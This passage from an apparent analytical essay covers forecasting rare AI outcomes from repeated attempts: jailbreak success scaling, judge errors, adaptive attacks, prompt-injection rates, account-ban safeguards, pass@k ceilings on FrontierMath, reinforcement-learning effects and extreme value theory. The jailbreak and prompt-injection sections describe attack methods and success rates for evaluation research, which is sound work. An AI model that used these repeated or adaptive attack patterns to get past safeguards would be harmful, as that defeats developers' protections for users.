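Method A either works quickly or hardly works at all. Under the fitted distributions, about 26% of requests have a success probability below 1 in 1,000 with method A, compared with 11% for method B. Additional attempts barely raise the success rate on those requests, so method A's early lead disappears.

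The ranking of models can also change with the number of attempts. With method B and the same judge, the fitted single-attempt success rate is about 5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 15% for GPT-4.1-mini, so Llama looks three times as resistant. After 1,000 attempts per request, however, Llama had answered 97.6% of the requests and GPT-4.1-mini 92.6%. A developer who ranks models or attack methods by one attempt per request may therefore focus on the wrong ones.

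### Beyond a tenfold extrapolation

Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 is only a tenfold extrapolation. Even if the power law is right, an error of 0.1 in the estimate of α makes the forecast failure rate wrong by a factor of (N/n)^0.1, which is 1.26 for a tenfold extrapolation and 2.5 for a ten-thousandfold one.

The beta model may not be the right one. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 forbidden requests with two small Qwen models and compared the results with forecasts based on up to 100 attempts. The beta model's forecasts of the failure rate were typically wrong by a factor of 1.25 to 1.9, depending on the Qwen model and the judge. An alternative model, in which the logarithms of the success probabilities follow a bell curve, was typically wrong by a factor of 1.04 to 1.23. However, Biroli fitted the alternative to 30,000 outputs per request, so the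 result is better evidence about the curve's shape than about how accurate forecasts from a small number of attempts can be.

Under the beta model, the power law's exponent settles at α, but Biroli found that it kept rising. For the larger Qwen model under the HarmBench judge, it was 0.24 at 100 attempts, 0.53 at 1,000 and 0.65 at 3,000. A forecaster who fixes the exponent early will therefore expect too many refusals later, which could be why SABER's forecasts tend to be low.

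Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found a sharper change, from slow polynomial growth to exponential growth, when the attack was stronger. Biroli suspects that the length of the request list explains such changes. Once a model has answered nearly everything on a list of 400, the remaining failure rate depends on the single hardest request, and the failure rate on any one request falls exponentially with repeated attempts. If that is right, we can infer little from the speed-up about the much longer list of things the public might ask.

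### What the judge gets wrong

SABER forecasts how often a judge will label an attempt successful, not how often a model gives harmful help. Repeated attempts increase the difference, because one false positive is enough to count a request as answered. If a model never complies and the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, about 10% of requests will appear to have succeeded after 100 attempts each, and about 63% after 1,000.

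Real judges can be much worse than that. Biroli checked 500 outputs by hand and estimated that 14% of the outputs flagged by one judge, Granite Guardian, were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench judge. On the 20 hardest requests, Granite Guardian flagged about 1.4% of outputs, and two of the 97 flagged outputs that he could classify were harmful. With a 1.4% flag rate, 100 attempts have roughly a three-in-four chance of producing at least one flag, and nearly all such flags would be false. The hardest requests determine the forecast at large N, so false flags on these requests distort it most. The HarmBench judge was stricter and missed most of the harmful outputs that at least one of the two judges caught.

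*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that measured success rates can vary widely with the choice of judge. Repeating unchanged requests had a 100% success rate when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, 50% with a stricter judge, and about 42% in an informal manual review.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 6,642 outputs and found them little better than chance. The judges would do better in ordinary use, because an earlier automatic judge had already labeled all these outputs harmful, which removed the obvious refusals. People nevertheless rated only 1,437 of them harmful. In one comparison, the repeated-sampling attack had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The paper recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first.

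SABER's results show the effect on a smaller scale. Switching between its two judges changed the measured ASR@1000 by 4.1 points on average, more than twice the average forecasting error. For method B against Llama, the rate fell from 97.6% to 88.0%, so Llama no longer appeared more vulnerable than GPT-4.1-mini. Human checks of a sample of the flagged outputs can correct for this, but better extrapolation can't.

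### Attackers who adapt

Beta-binomial forecasts don't cover jailbreaks that adapt to the model's replies, as Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge. Recent results suggest that adaptation can matter far more than the number of attempts. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with fixed and adaptive attacks. The fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts against each model. Nearly all the confirmed successes came from adaptive attacks that were revised after refusals, usually within one or two revisions.

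A forecast based on fixed methods will therefore underestimate what an adaptive attacker can do. Extrapolating from an adaptive attacker's first few tries may give too high a forecast, because AI4I found that further revisions added little.

Jailbreak success also depends on the attacker's ability. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* covers more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A value of α measured with this year's attacking model may be too low, or irrelevant, when users have a better one.

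In a public challenge, 6,000 attempts at prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an AI system reads, all failed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) warned that this did not guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would also fail. By the rule of three, 6,000 failures put the success probability below about 1 in 2,000, but only for attempts like those already made.

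### Safeguards that count attempts

SABER's formula sets no limit on an attacker's attempts, but in public use a developer may suspend an account after a few suspicious queries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because harmful queries often led to account suspensions, which would have interrupted the experiments and biased the results.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes measuring the effect of bans separately. In the main test, the developer lets testers continue after an offence that would normally close their account, but adds a time penalty to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get round a ban, and this time determines the penalty. The result is a curve of successes against hours of effort rather than against attempts.

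Suppose that a developer closes an account after 20 attempts and that replacing it takes two hours. A thousand attempts then require 50 accounts and about 100 hours, which will deter many people whom a 1,000-attempt forecast would count as successful. Blocking reduces the total number of attempts across all users less, since 50 people who make 20 attempts each also make 1,000. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' example also updates its safeguards every 24 hours using newly discovered jailbreaks, so the success probability changes for an attacker who spreads attempts over several weeks.

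Even without bans, a forecast applies only to the safeguards and setting tested. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for one prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted programming environment, the same attack failed in all 200 attempts.

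### From refusals to hard tasks

Kazdan and colleagues' forecasts for mathematics and programming showed that the statistical method can also be applied to capability. The accuracy figures for jailbreaks probably don't apply there, because a model can refuse a request and fail a task for different reasons. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* hypothesizes that safety training makes harmful answers less likely without eliminating them. If so, repeated attempts draw out answers the model can already give, whereas on a hard task the model may lack the ability.

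The records are consistent with this, though they involve different models. Under the strictest labels, Biroli's models left at most 43 of 400 forbidden requests (11%) unanswered after 10,000 attempts. In Brown and colleagues' programming contests, 62% of tasks were still unsolved after the same number of attempts.

Jailbreak tests also measure a model's willingness more than its skill. SABER's general-purpose judge is instructed to accept computer code that contains errors, and the human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice. If only one such answer in ten works, 1,000 attempts are equivalent to about 100, so in the earlier example with α = 0.4 the success rate would be about 50% instead of 80%. This assumes that the share of working answers is the same for every request, but it is probably smaller for requests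 that demand more skill.

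## Tasks out of reach and answers no one can check

More attempts help a user only if at least one of them can succeed and the user can tell which one did. A forecast that extends a pass@k curve to a million attempts usually assumes both, but on hard tasks either assumption can be false.

### Zero or one in a million

No number of failures can show that a success probability is exactly zero. An exact zero is also rare in theory, because a language model gives nearly every possible text some probability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that, with enough attempts, even random text would include a correct solution. Producing one particular 20-token solution at random from 100,000 possible tokens would take about 10^100 attempts. Exact zeros come mainly from test settings, such as a length limit too short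 for any solution or a rule that stops the model from choosing unlikely tokens.

A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the success probability, p, is above or below roughly 1/N, where N is the number of attempts users will make. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), a study by a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the example of a problem that takes ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. Then p is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, and an even chance of success takes about 709 attempts. A tester who stopped after 100 attempts would have a 91% chance of seeing no success. With twenty such steps, an even chance would take about 727,000 attempts, which is too many for most tests but not for the users of a popular product.

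### GPT-5 on the same problems 32 times

The study used FrontierMath, a set of problems written by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Most answers are large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are unlikely. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in the three easier tiers 32 times, with a limit of a million tokens per attempt.

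| Attempts per problem | Problems solved at least once | Share of the 290 | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 points |

On average, each doubling of the number of attempts added about one point less than the one before. If that continued, going to 64 attempts would add another half a point and further attempts would add nothing, so Epoch AI put GPT-5's ceiling below 50%.

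Other curves fit the table nearly as well. Going from 16 to 32 attempts cut the number of unsolved problems by 2.5%, from 160 to 156. If every further doubling also cut it by 2.5%, as under a power law, GPT-5 would solve about 63% of the problems given a million attempts at each, compared with 47% under Epoch AI's pattern. The two forecasts differ by only about one percentage point at 64 attempts. The cuts had shrunk from 8% at the first doubling to 2.5% at this one, which suggests a ceiling, but Epoch AI acknowledges that the curve could also keep rising very slowly without one.

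As a check, Epoch AI randomly picked ten of the 125 problems that no model had solved in any run, and gave GPT-5 100 more attempts at each. It solved none. This is some evidence that slightly more than 32 attempts would not solve many more problems, but ten is a small sample. If GPT-5 had been certain to solve 30 of the 125 within another 100 attempts, a random ten would still have included none of those 30 about 6% of the time. If all ten had been ten-step problems like the one above, GPT-5 would have had a 38% chance of failing all 1,000 extra attempts.

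Epoch AI also pooled the GPT-5 runs with 95 runs of other models and setups. Together, the runs solved 165 problems, or 57%. Most models solved much the same problems, and GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one that nothing else did. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web, solved 14 that nothing else did. It solved 27% of the problems with one run and 49% with 16.

Epoch AI estimated a ceiling of 70% for all these models together. This included 7 points added for unlimited further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and 6 points for everything else. The 6 points were a guess, based on how much more ChatGPT Agent seemed able to gain.

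### What happened to the ceiling

Newer models passed 70% within a year. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), a review of AI forecasts, reports that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. Epoch AI had estimated a ceiling only for the models of October 2025, and it expected single-run scores to reach 70% in the first half of 2026, so the later result doesn't refute its estimate. But the ceiling would have been far too low as a limit on what users would get from AI a year later.

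Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found the same problem with software repairs. The data covered 175 AI systems and 500 repairs, and each system counted as one attempt. Iyengar used the results of 4 to 32 systems to forecast how many repairs at least one of the others would get right. The best methods were off by about 2 percentage points when the systems used for the forecast were chosen at random, but every method predicted far too few successes when it used only the few oldest systems.

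The random selections also show that allowing for impossible tasks improves the forecasts. All 175 systems failed at the same 26 repairs. A beta distribution, which makes no allowance for such tasks, had an average error of 3.8 points. A more flexible distribution that could give some tasks exactly zero chance of success had an average error of 2.2. A power law did about as well on average, at 1.9, but its forecasts for the largest number of systems were consistently too high.

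Faulty problems distort Epoch AI's estimate more than newer models do. If the official answer is wrong, even a very good model has almost no chance of being marked correct. Epoch AI had assumed that 10% of the problems were faulty, which left 20% that were sound but out of reach. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version followed on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 42% of the problems across all tiers had errors. Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the three easier tiers and removed five.

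At that rate, about 124 of the 290 problems in the repeated-run study were faulty, nearly the same as the number that no model had solved. Only 87 problems, or 30%, were above the estimated ceiling. If the faults were spread evenly, about 17% of the set would be sound problems out of reach. If they were concentrated among the unsolved problems, as seems likely, that share could be close to zero. Some of the ten problems in the extra test were probably faulty too. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that all models' scores rose after the correction, so models had been losing marks for right answers. Epoch AI did not publish a new ceiling with the corrected problems. The 70% figure still describes how those models would have scored on the old set, but it is no longer good evidence that a fifth of the problems were beyond them.

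### Whether training narrows the range

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train models to reason. The model attempts each training problem several times, a program checks the answers, and the training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this lets a model solve problems that the base model, the version before this training, could never solve. Some argue that it reduces the set of problems the model can solve.

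Yue and colleagues compared base and trained models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Base models could solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems and confirmed that most of the base models' rare successes were not lucky guesses. They concluded that the training makes a model more reliable at what it can already do but does not add new abilities. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did raise success at every number of attempts.

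If they are right, a developer may see the ordinary test score rise while the best result from many attempts gets worse. Liu and colleagues argued the opposite in *ProRL* (May 2025). According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), their position is that prolonged training expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* found that much of the evidence for a narrowing was weaker than it looked. Under the usual length limits, only one of nine public models showed both a significant early gain and a significant later loss, and only narrowly. That result was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. Length limits also distorted the comparisons. One base model hit an 8,000-token limit on 31% of its attempts, compared with 12% for a trained version.

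The paper then raised the limit to 32,000 tokens and compared four trained models with their base models on 1,060 new competition problems:

| Trained model | Lead over base model, one attempt | Lead over base model, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | +7.6 points | -2.0 points |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | +11.4 points | -2.1 points |
| AceReason, 7 billion | +5.3 points | +0.8 points |
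| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | +3.7 points | -0.1 points |

The losses were statistically significant for the two smaller models, including Liu and colleagues' own. Neither larger model showed a significant loss. In a separate experiment with up to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 problems, four versions trained by reinforcement learning fell behind their base model at around 200 attempts and never caught up. A version trained on worked solutions outperformed the base model throughout.

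The losses came from 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve. On these, the trained model had settled on one wrong answer. For example, the base model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that such losses can hide real gains. Some problems that their base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, though more problems became unsolvable. Extending training from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised pass@1 by only 0.4 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.6. When they trained only on problems the model had just failed eight times out of eight, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult problems. But 256 failures don't rule out a success probability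 of 1 in 1,000, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems on rare occasions.

The difficulty of the training problems also seems to matter. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) first trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 steps. Subsequent reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems of that length. It improved pass@128 on longer problems when the models practiced on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which they could solve only occasionally.

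There is less evidence from tasks with tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a model on questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first. Reinforcement learning raised the number solved within 64 attempts from 77 to 81 out of 100. After training, the model solved five questions it had previously failed and failed one it had previously solved. If training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time.

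*What Broke & Why* (November 2026), the most recent study, again finds a narrowing. Reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score of Qwen3-14B, an open model, by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. Together, these studies suggest that a model often loses a few percent of the problems it could occasionally solve before the training, and can gain others near the edge of its ability. A curve measured on the base model is therefore a poor guide to the trained model that users get.

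### When accepted answers are mostly wrong

A user who can't recognise a right answer may have to rely on an imperfect check. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 0.1% of the time, and the user has a check that accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. In 100,000 attempts, the model gives about 100 right answers and 99,900 wrong ones. The check accepts all 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. More attempts produce more accepted answers, but the share that is right stays the same.

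Iyengar derives a formula for a user who picks one accepted answer at random. Let f be the share of wrong answers that the check accepts, and suppose it accepts all right ones. The share of attempts it accepts is s = p + f(1 - p), and after N attempts:

chance of picking a right answer = (p/s) × (1 - (1 - s)^N)

The second factor is the chance that the check has accepted anything at all, which approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor, p/s, is the ceiling. In the example:

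| Attempts | Chance that at least one answer is right | Chance that the user picks a right one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 9.1% |

The imperfect check hardly matters for up to ten attempts, but by 10,000 attempts a forecast based on pass@k is too high by a factor of eleven. For at least half of the accepted answers to be right, the check must accept wrong answers no more often than the model produces right ones. A result that occurs once in a million attempts therefore needs a check that passes no more than about one wrong answer in a million.

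A poor check can still save work if the user also has a better but slower one. In the example, the user would have to examine about 11 accepted answers to find each right one, instead of 1,000 unfiltered answers.

### How well real checks do

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on short programming tasks. They accepted a program if it passed the task's standard tests, then used a much larger set to check whether it was correct. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For many weak models, even unlimited attempts could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time.

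They also calculated the best number of attempts when an accepted wrong program does harm, for example by adding a bug to a product. Even if attempts cost nothing, the best number was often below ten. The model solves easy tasks early, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. If a wrong program did more harm than a right one did good, the best number for some weak models was zero attempts.

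Iyengar instead measured the share of a model's wrong programs that pass the standard tests. Stronger models had a higher share, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the 2024 result because stronger models write far fewer wrong programs. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 97% of the programs that pass are right, compared with 88% for a weak model that is right 10% of the time and has 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. Still, a developer can't assume that a check will catch the same share of errors from this year's model as it did from last year's.

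When no program can check the answers to mathematics problems, users often take the model's most common answer. Over repeated attempts, Llama 3 8B gave at least one right answer on 98% of competition mathematics problems, but its most common answer was right on only about 43%. If a model rarely gets a problem right, it will usually give some wrong answer more often than the right one.

Using other language models to judge the answers also has limits, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one set of 11,015 wrong mathematics answers, a third were judged correct by at least six of eight models. Taking the majority of nine judgments instead of one barely changed the share of right answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change added 4.8 points with 64 attempts per question, so extra judgments can help when judges make different mistakes.

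These errors also affect forecasts. Iyengar used 32 attempts per task to predict how often a user would end up with a right answer after as many as 8,192 attempts. With a simulated imperfect check, a power law was off by an average of 7.6 points and a forecast from the formula by 1.9. With real tests for programming contests, the power law was off by 2.8 points and the formula by 2.1. Forecasts that extended the pass@k curve and ignored the check's mistakes were off by 6 to 24 points with real checks.

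### Proofs and tasks without a cheap check

Formal proofs are the main exception. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. In the formula, f is zero, so users can benefit from the whole pass@k curve. A model that finds a proof once in a million attempts is useful to anyone who can pay for a million attempts, because a computer discards the failures. Stroebl and colleagues note that rejecting some right answers matters less than accepting wrong ones, because more attempts can make up for the rejections. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses Lean to mark attempts at open problems. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

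Proofs in ordinary language take much longer to check. Scientific American reported that paid experts met for two days of intensive review to grade AI-written solutions, and found some hard to classify. That was still fast compared with the half a year or more it takes to review a typical proof. If experts have time to read 20 proofs, and each proof has a 0.1% chance of being correct, they have about a 2% chance of finding a correct one. That chance is the same whether the model wrote 20 proofs or 20 million, unless something helps the experts choose which to read.

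Some answers can't be checked by reading them. A chemist with 1,000 proposed recipes for a new material may have to make each one to find out whether it works. Someone with instructions for a weapon has the same problem, and testing them is also dangerous and risks getting caught. If each trial takes a week, one person can test about 50 answers a year. A one-year forecast for that person should use pass@50 at most, even if the model can write a million answers in an afternoon.

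## The maximum over a population of users

Repeated attempts at a fixed list of tasks show what one persistent user might get. After release, many people pursue the same goal in different ways, and the best-case result is the highest that any of them gets. Engineers and hydrologists face a similar problem when they estimate the worst flood of the next thousand years from a few decades of records. They use extreme value theory, the mathematics of how the largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows.

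### The largest of n draws

Suppose each attempt gets a score, and let F(x) be the chance that one attempt scores x or less. The best of n attempts scores x or less only if all n of them do. If the attempts are independent draws from the same distribution, then:

chance that the best of n scores at most x = F(x)^n

This is the independence formula again, with 1 - F(x), the chance of beating x, in place of p.

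On average, one attempt in n scores above the 1 - 1/n quantile. The probability that none of n attempts does is F(x)^n = (1 - 1/n)^n, which is close to 1/e, or 37%, when n is large. The best of n attempts therefore exceeds that quantile about 63% of the time. To forecast the best of a million attempts, a developer has to know roughly what score one attempt in a million exceeds.

Even a developer who knew F exactly could give only a range for the top score. Solving F(x)^n = 0.05 and F(x)^n = 0.95 for x gives the ends of a range that contains the top score 90% of the time. For a million attempts, this range runs from the score that one attempt in 334,000 exceeds to the score that one in 19.5 million exceeds. Scores ranked below the best vary less. If scores follow an exponential distribution, the standard deviation of the tenth-best score is about a quarter of the best score's. The score that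 at least ten users will reach is therefore easier to forecast than the record.

### Equal at 1 in 1,000, far apart at 1 in a million

Suppose a test shows that one attempt in 1,000 scores above 100. The table extrapolates from that point using four common distributions. The uniform and exponential distributions start at zero, and the normal distribution (the bell curve) is centred on zero. The Pareto distribution has exponent 2, so doubling the score divides the chance of exceeding it by four.

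| Distribution | Score that 1 in 1,000 exceeds | Score that 1 in 1,000,000 exceeds | Best of a million, nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100 | 100.1 | 100.1 |
| Normal | 100 | 154 | 146–172 |
| Exponential | 100 | 200 | 184–243 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 100 | 3,162 | 1,830–13,960 |

A thousandfold increase in attempts barely raises the best score if scores are uniformly distributed, but multiplies it by 32 if they follow a Pareto distribution. The best Pareto score is also much harder to predict, because the top of its range is more than seven times the bottom.

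A tester could use ordinary scores to tell these distributions apart if real scores followed the same curve throughout, but they may follow one curve near the average and another in the tail. Human height follows a bell curve closely for most people, but more people are extremely short or extremely tall than that curve predicts. The scoring system sometimes determines whether scores have an upper limit, as with marks out of 100, though the money an AI agent earns for its user has no obvious limit.

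### Why only three limits are possible

A forecaster can't list every possible tail, but the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem makes that unnecessary. It says that the largest of many draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, can settle into only three kinds of distribution. Three of the examples above lead to one kind each:

| One draw | Chance for the best of n | Limit as n grows | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
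| Exponential: exceeds x with chance e^(-x) | at most ln n + x: (1 - e^(-x)/n)^n | exp(-e^(-x)) | Gumbel |
| Pareto: exceeds x with chance 1/x^2 | at most x × √n: (1 - 1/(n × x^2))^n | exp(-1/x^2) | Fréchet |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | at most 1 - y/n: (1 - y/n)^n | e^(-y) | Weibull |

The exponents in the Fréchet and Weibull forms depend on the original distribution. The normal and exponential distributions both lead to the Gumbel form, but they gave different forecasts in the first table, 154 and 200, so knowing the limiting form isn't enough for an accurate forecast at a finite number of attempts.

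We can see why there are only three families by splitting the attempts into m equal groups. The overall best is the best of the m group bests. If the group bests follow a limiting distribution G, the overall best follows G^m, which must be G again after a shift and a change of scale. Only the three families have that property.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a useful limit exists. If one attempt in 10,000 gets full marks on an exam, the best of a million attempts will almost certainly get full marks, and no rescaling turns the distribution of that best score into one of the three forms.

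Statisticians usually combine the three in one formula, the generalised extreme value distribution:

exp(-(1 + ξx)^(-1/ξ))

The shape parameter is ξ (xi). *Effects of Stochastic Parametrization on Extreme Value Statistics* (2019) describes its three cases. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and falls as a power law. If ξ is zero, the tail falls exponentially. If ξ is negative, the distribution has an upper limit.

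The shape parameter ξ also determines how much further attempts raise the landmark score. Far out in the tail, each tenfold increase in attempts adds 10^ξ times as many points as the previous one. With ξ = 0, every tenfold increase adds the same number of points. With ξ = -0.2, each adds 37% less than the one before, so the score approaches a limit. With ξ = 0.2, each adds 58% more than the one before.

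### Forecasting from the scores above a threshold

One way to estimate ξ is to divide the results into large blocks, keep the best of each and fit the generalised extreme value distribution to those. This discards most of the good scores. Since the 1970s, statisticians have developed an alternative that uses every score above some high threshold u. For almost any distribution that has one of the three limits, these scores approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution:

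share of them that exceed u + y ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(-1/ξ)

Here ξ is the same shape parameter as before, and σ sets how far the scores typically spread above the threshold. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(-y/σ). If a share s of all attempts score above u, rearranging gives the score that one attempt in N exceeds:

u + (σ/ξ) × ((N × s)^ξ - 1), or u + σ × ln(N × s) when ξ = 0

Suppose that in a test of 10,000 attempts at a task with no maximum score, 100 attempts score above 70, and that σ is 5 points. The forecasts for three values of ξ are:

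| Shape ξ | Score that 1 in 1,000 exceeds | Score that 1 in 1,000,000 exceeds | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.2 | 79 | 91 | 95 |
| 0 | 82 | 116 | none |
| 0.2 | 85 | 203 | none |

The three forecasts are within six points of each other at the level we can check with the test, but more than 100 points apart at the level that matters after release, so we can't use the test to tell which is right. The usual estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of scores above the threshold. With 100 such scores and a true ξ of zero, the standard error is about 0.1, and estimates from -0.2 to 0.2 would be unremarkable. Narrowing that range to -0.05 to 0.05 would take about 1,500 scores above the threshold, or 150,000 attempts.

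Lowering the threshold is an easier way to get more scores, but it includes more ordinary ones, which may not follow the formula. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes this choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) warns that the choice also requires balancing a good fit to the available data against the quality of the extrapolation, especially to much higher levels. A tester who picks the threshold with the best fit may therefore get a poor forecast.

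Researchers have applied this theory to the best of a human population in sprinting. *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records* (2025) used roughly the top 5% of its observations and estimated ξ at about -0.20 for men and -0.17 for women. Negative values imply that there is a fastest possible time. The estimated limit for men was 9.56 seconds, 0.02 seconds faster than Usain Bolt's record.

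A negative estimate of ξ doesn't prove that there is a limit. A bell curve has no upper limit, but a generalised Pareto distribution with the same mean and variance as its top 5% has ξ = -0.13. This fitted distribution has an upper limit 5.2 standard deviations above the bell curve's mean, which about one in 11 million draws from the bell curve exceeds. A developer who tested a few thousand attempts could therefore find an apparent ceiling that users of a popular product would exceed.

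Jones and colleagues avoid estimating ξ by assuming a Gumbel-type tail for a transformed version of each query's success probability. This removes one source of random error but introduces a systematic error if the assumption is wrong.

### Users who differ in skill and effort

The formula F(x)^n treats every attempt as a draw from the same distribution. A two-level model lets users differ in how likely they are to succeed and how often they try.

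Let user i make m_i attempts, each with success probability p_i. Multiplying all the users' chances of failure together, as in the independence formula, gives for small p's:

chance that anyone succeeds ≈ 1 - e^(-S)

Here S is the expected number of successes, the sum of m_i × p_i over all users. For scored tasks, F(x)^n likewise becomes the product of F_i(x)^(m_i) over all users, where F_i is the distribution of user i's scores.

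Suppose a million users each make ten attempts at a difficult task. One user in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success on each attempt, perhaps because of specialist knowledge. For everyone else, the chance is 1 in 10 million.

| Group | Users | Attempts | Success probability | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 999,000 | 9,990,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 |
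| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | | 11 |

The chance that nobody succeeds is about 1 in 60,000. Ten of the eleven expected successes come from the skilled group, although it makes only a thousandth of the attempts.

Suppose the developer invites 500 randomly chosen users to a trial, with ten attempts each. The expected number of successes is 0.0055, so there is a 99.5% chance of seeing none. The trial has a 39% chance of including at least one skilled user, but a skilled user has only a 1% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. If all 500 testers were skilled, the trial would have a 99.3% chance of at least one success. Recruiting skilled testers helps far more here than recruiting more testers at random, provided the developer can identify skilled users.

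The result also depends on whether skilled users try more often. Keep the total at ten million attempts, but let each skilled user make 100. The expected number of successes rises to 101. If each skilled user tries only once, it falls to two. The average user's success probability is the same in every case, and multiplying it by the total number of attempts always gives 11. In general:

S = number of users × (average attempts × average success probability + covariance)

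The covariance is positive when users with higher success probabilities make more attempts and negative when they make fewer. A developer who measures skill and volume of use in separate studies will miss this covariance.

On scored tasks, whether a small skilled group beats the crowd depends on how much higher its average score is and how common extreme scores are. Suppose scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width. For the skilled group's 10,000 attempts, the landmark score is 3.7 standard deviations above the group's average. For the crowd's 9.99 million attempts, it is 5.2 standard deviations above the crowd's average. The skilled group needs an average about 1.5 standard deviations higher than the crowd's to have an even chance of getting the top score. If both tails were exponential, it would need an advantage of nearly 7 standard deviations, because the crowd would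 produce far more extreme scores.

### How much users really differ in skill

The 10,000-fold difference in skill was invented for the example, and measured differences among ordinary users are much smaller. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analyzed multiple-choice answers in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from 667 people, who worked alone and then with one of two older models, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The paper separated each person's ability from the difficulty of the questions and measured ability in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure.

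Working with a model instead of alone reduced the variance in people's ability from 1.39 to 0.58. At that variance, someone one standard deviation above average has about twice the average person's odds of success. If this spread followed a bell curve and also applied to a rare result, the most skilled user in a million would have about 37 times the average person's odds, but the whole population would produce only about a third more successes than one in which everyone was average. A 10,000-fold gap in odds would be 12 standard deviations.

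Multiple-choice questions probably understate the differences between users on harder work, where a user may need the same skill many times. If a result requires five unlikely steps in a row, and the user's ability affects each step equally, a user one standard deviation above average would be about 45 times as likely to succeed as the average user. Nobody has measured how much user ability matters for the rare results that concern developers.

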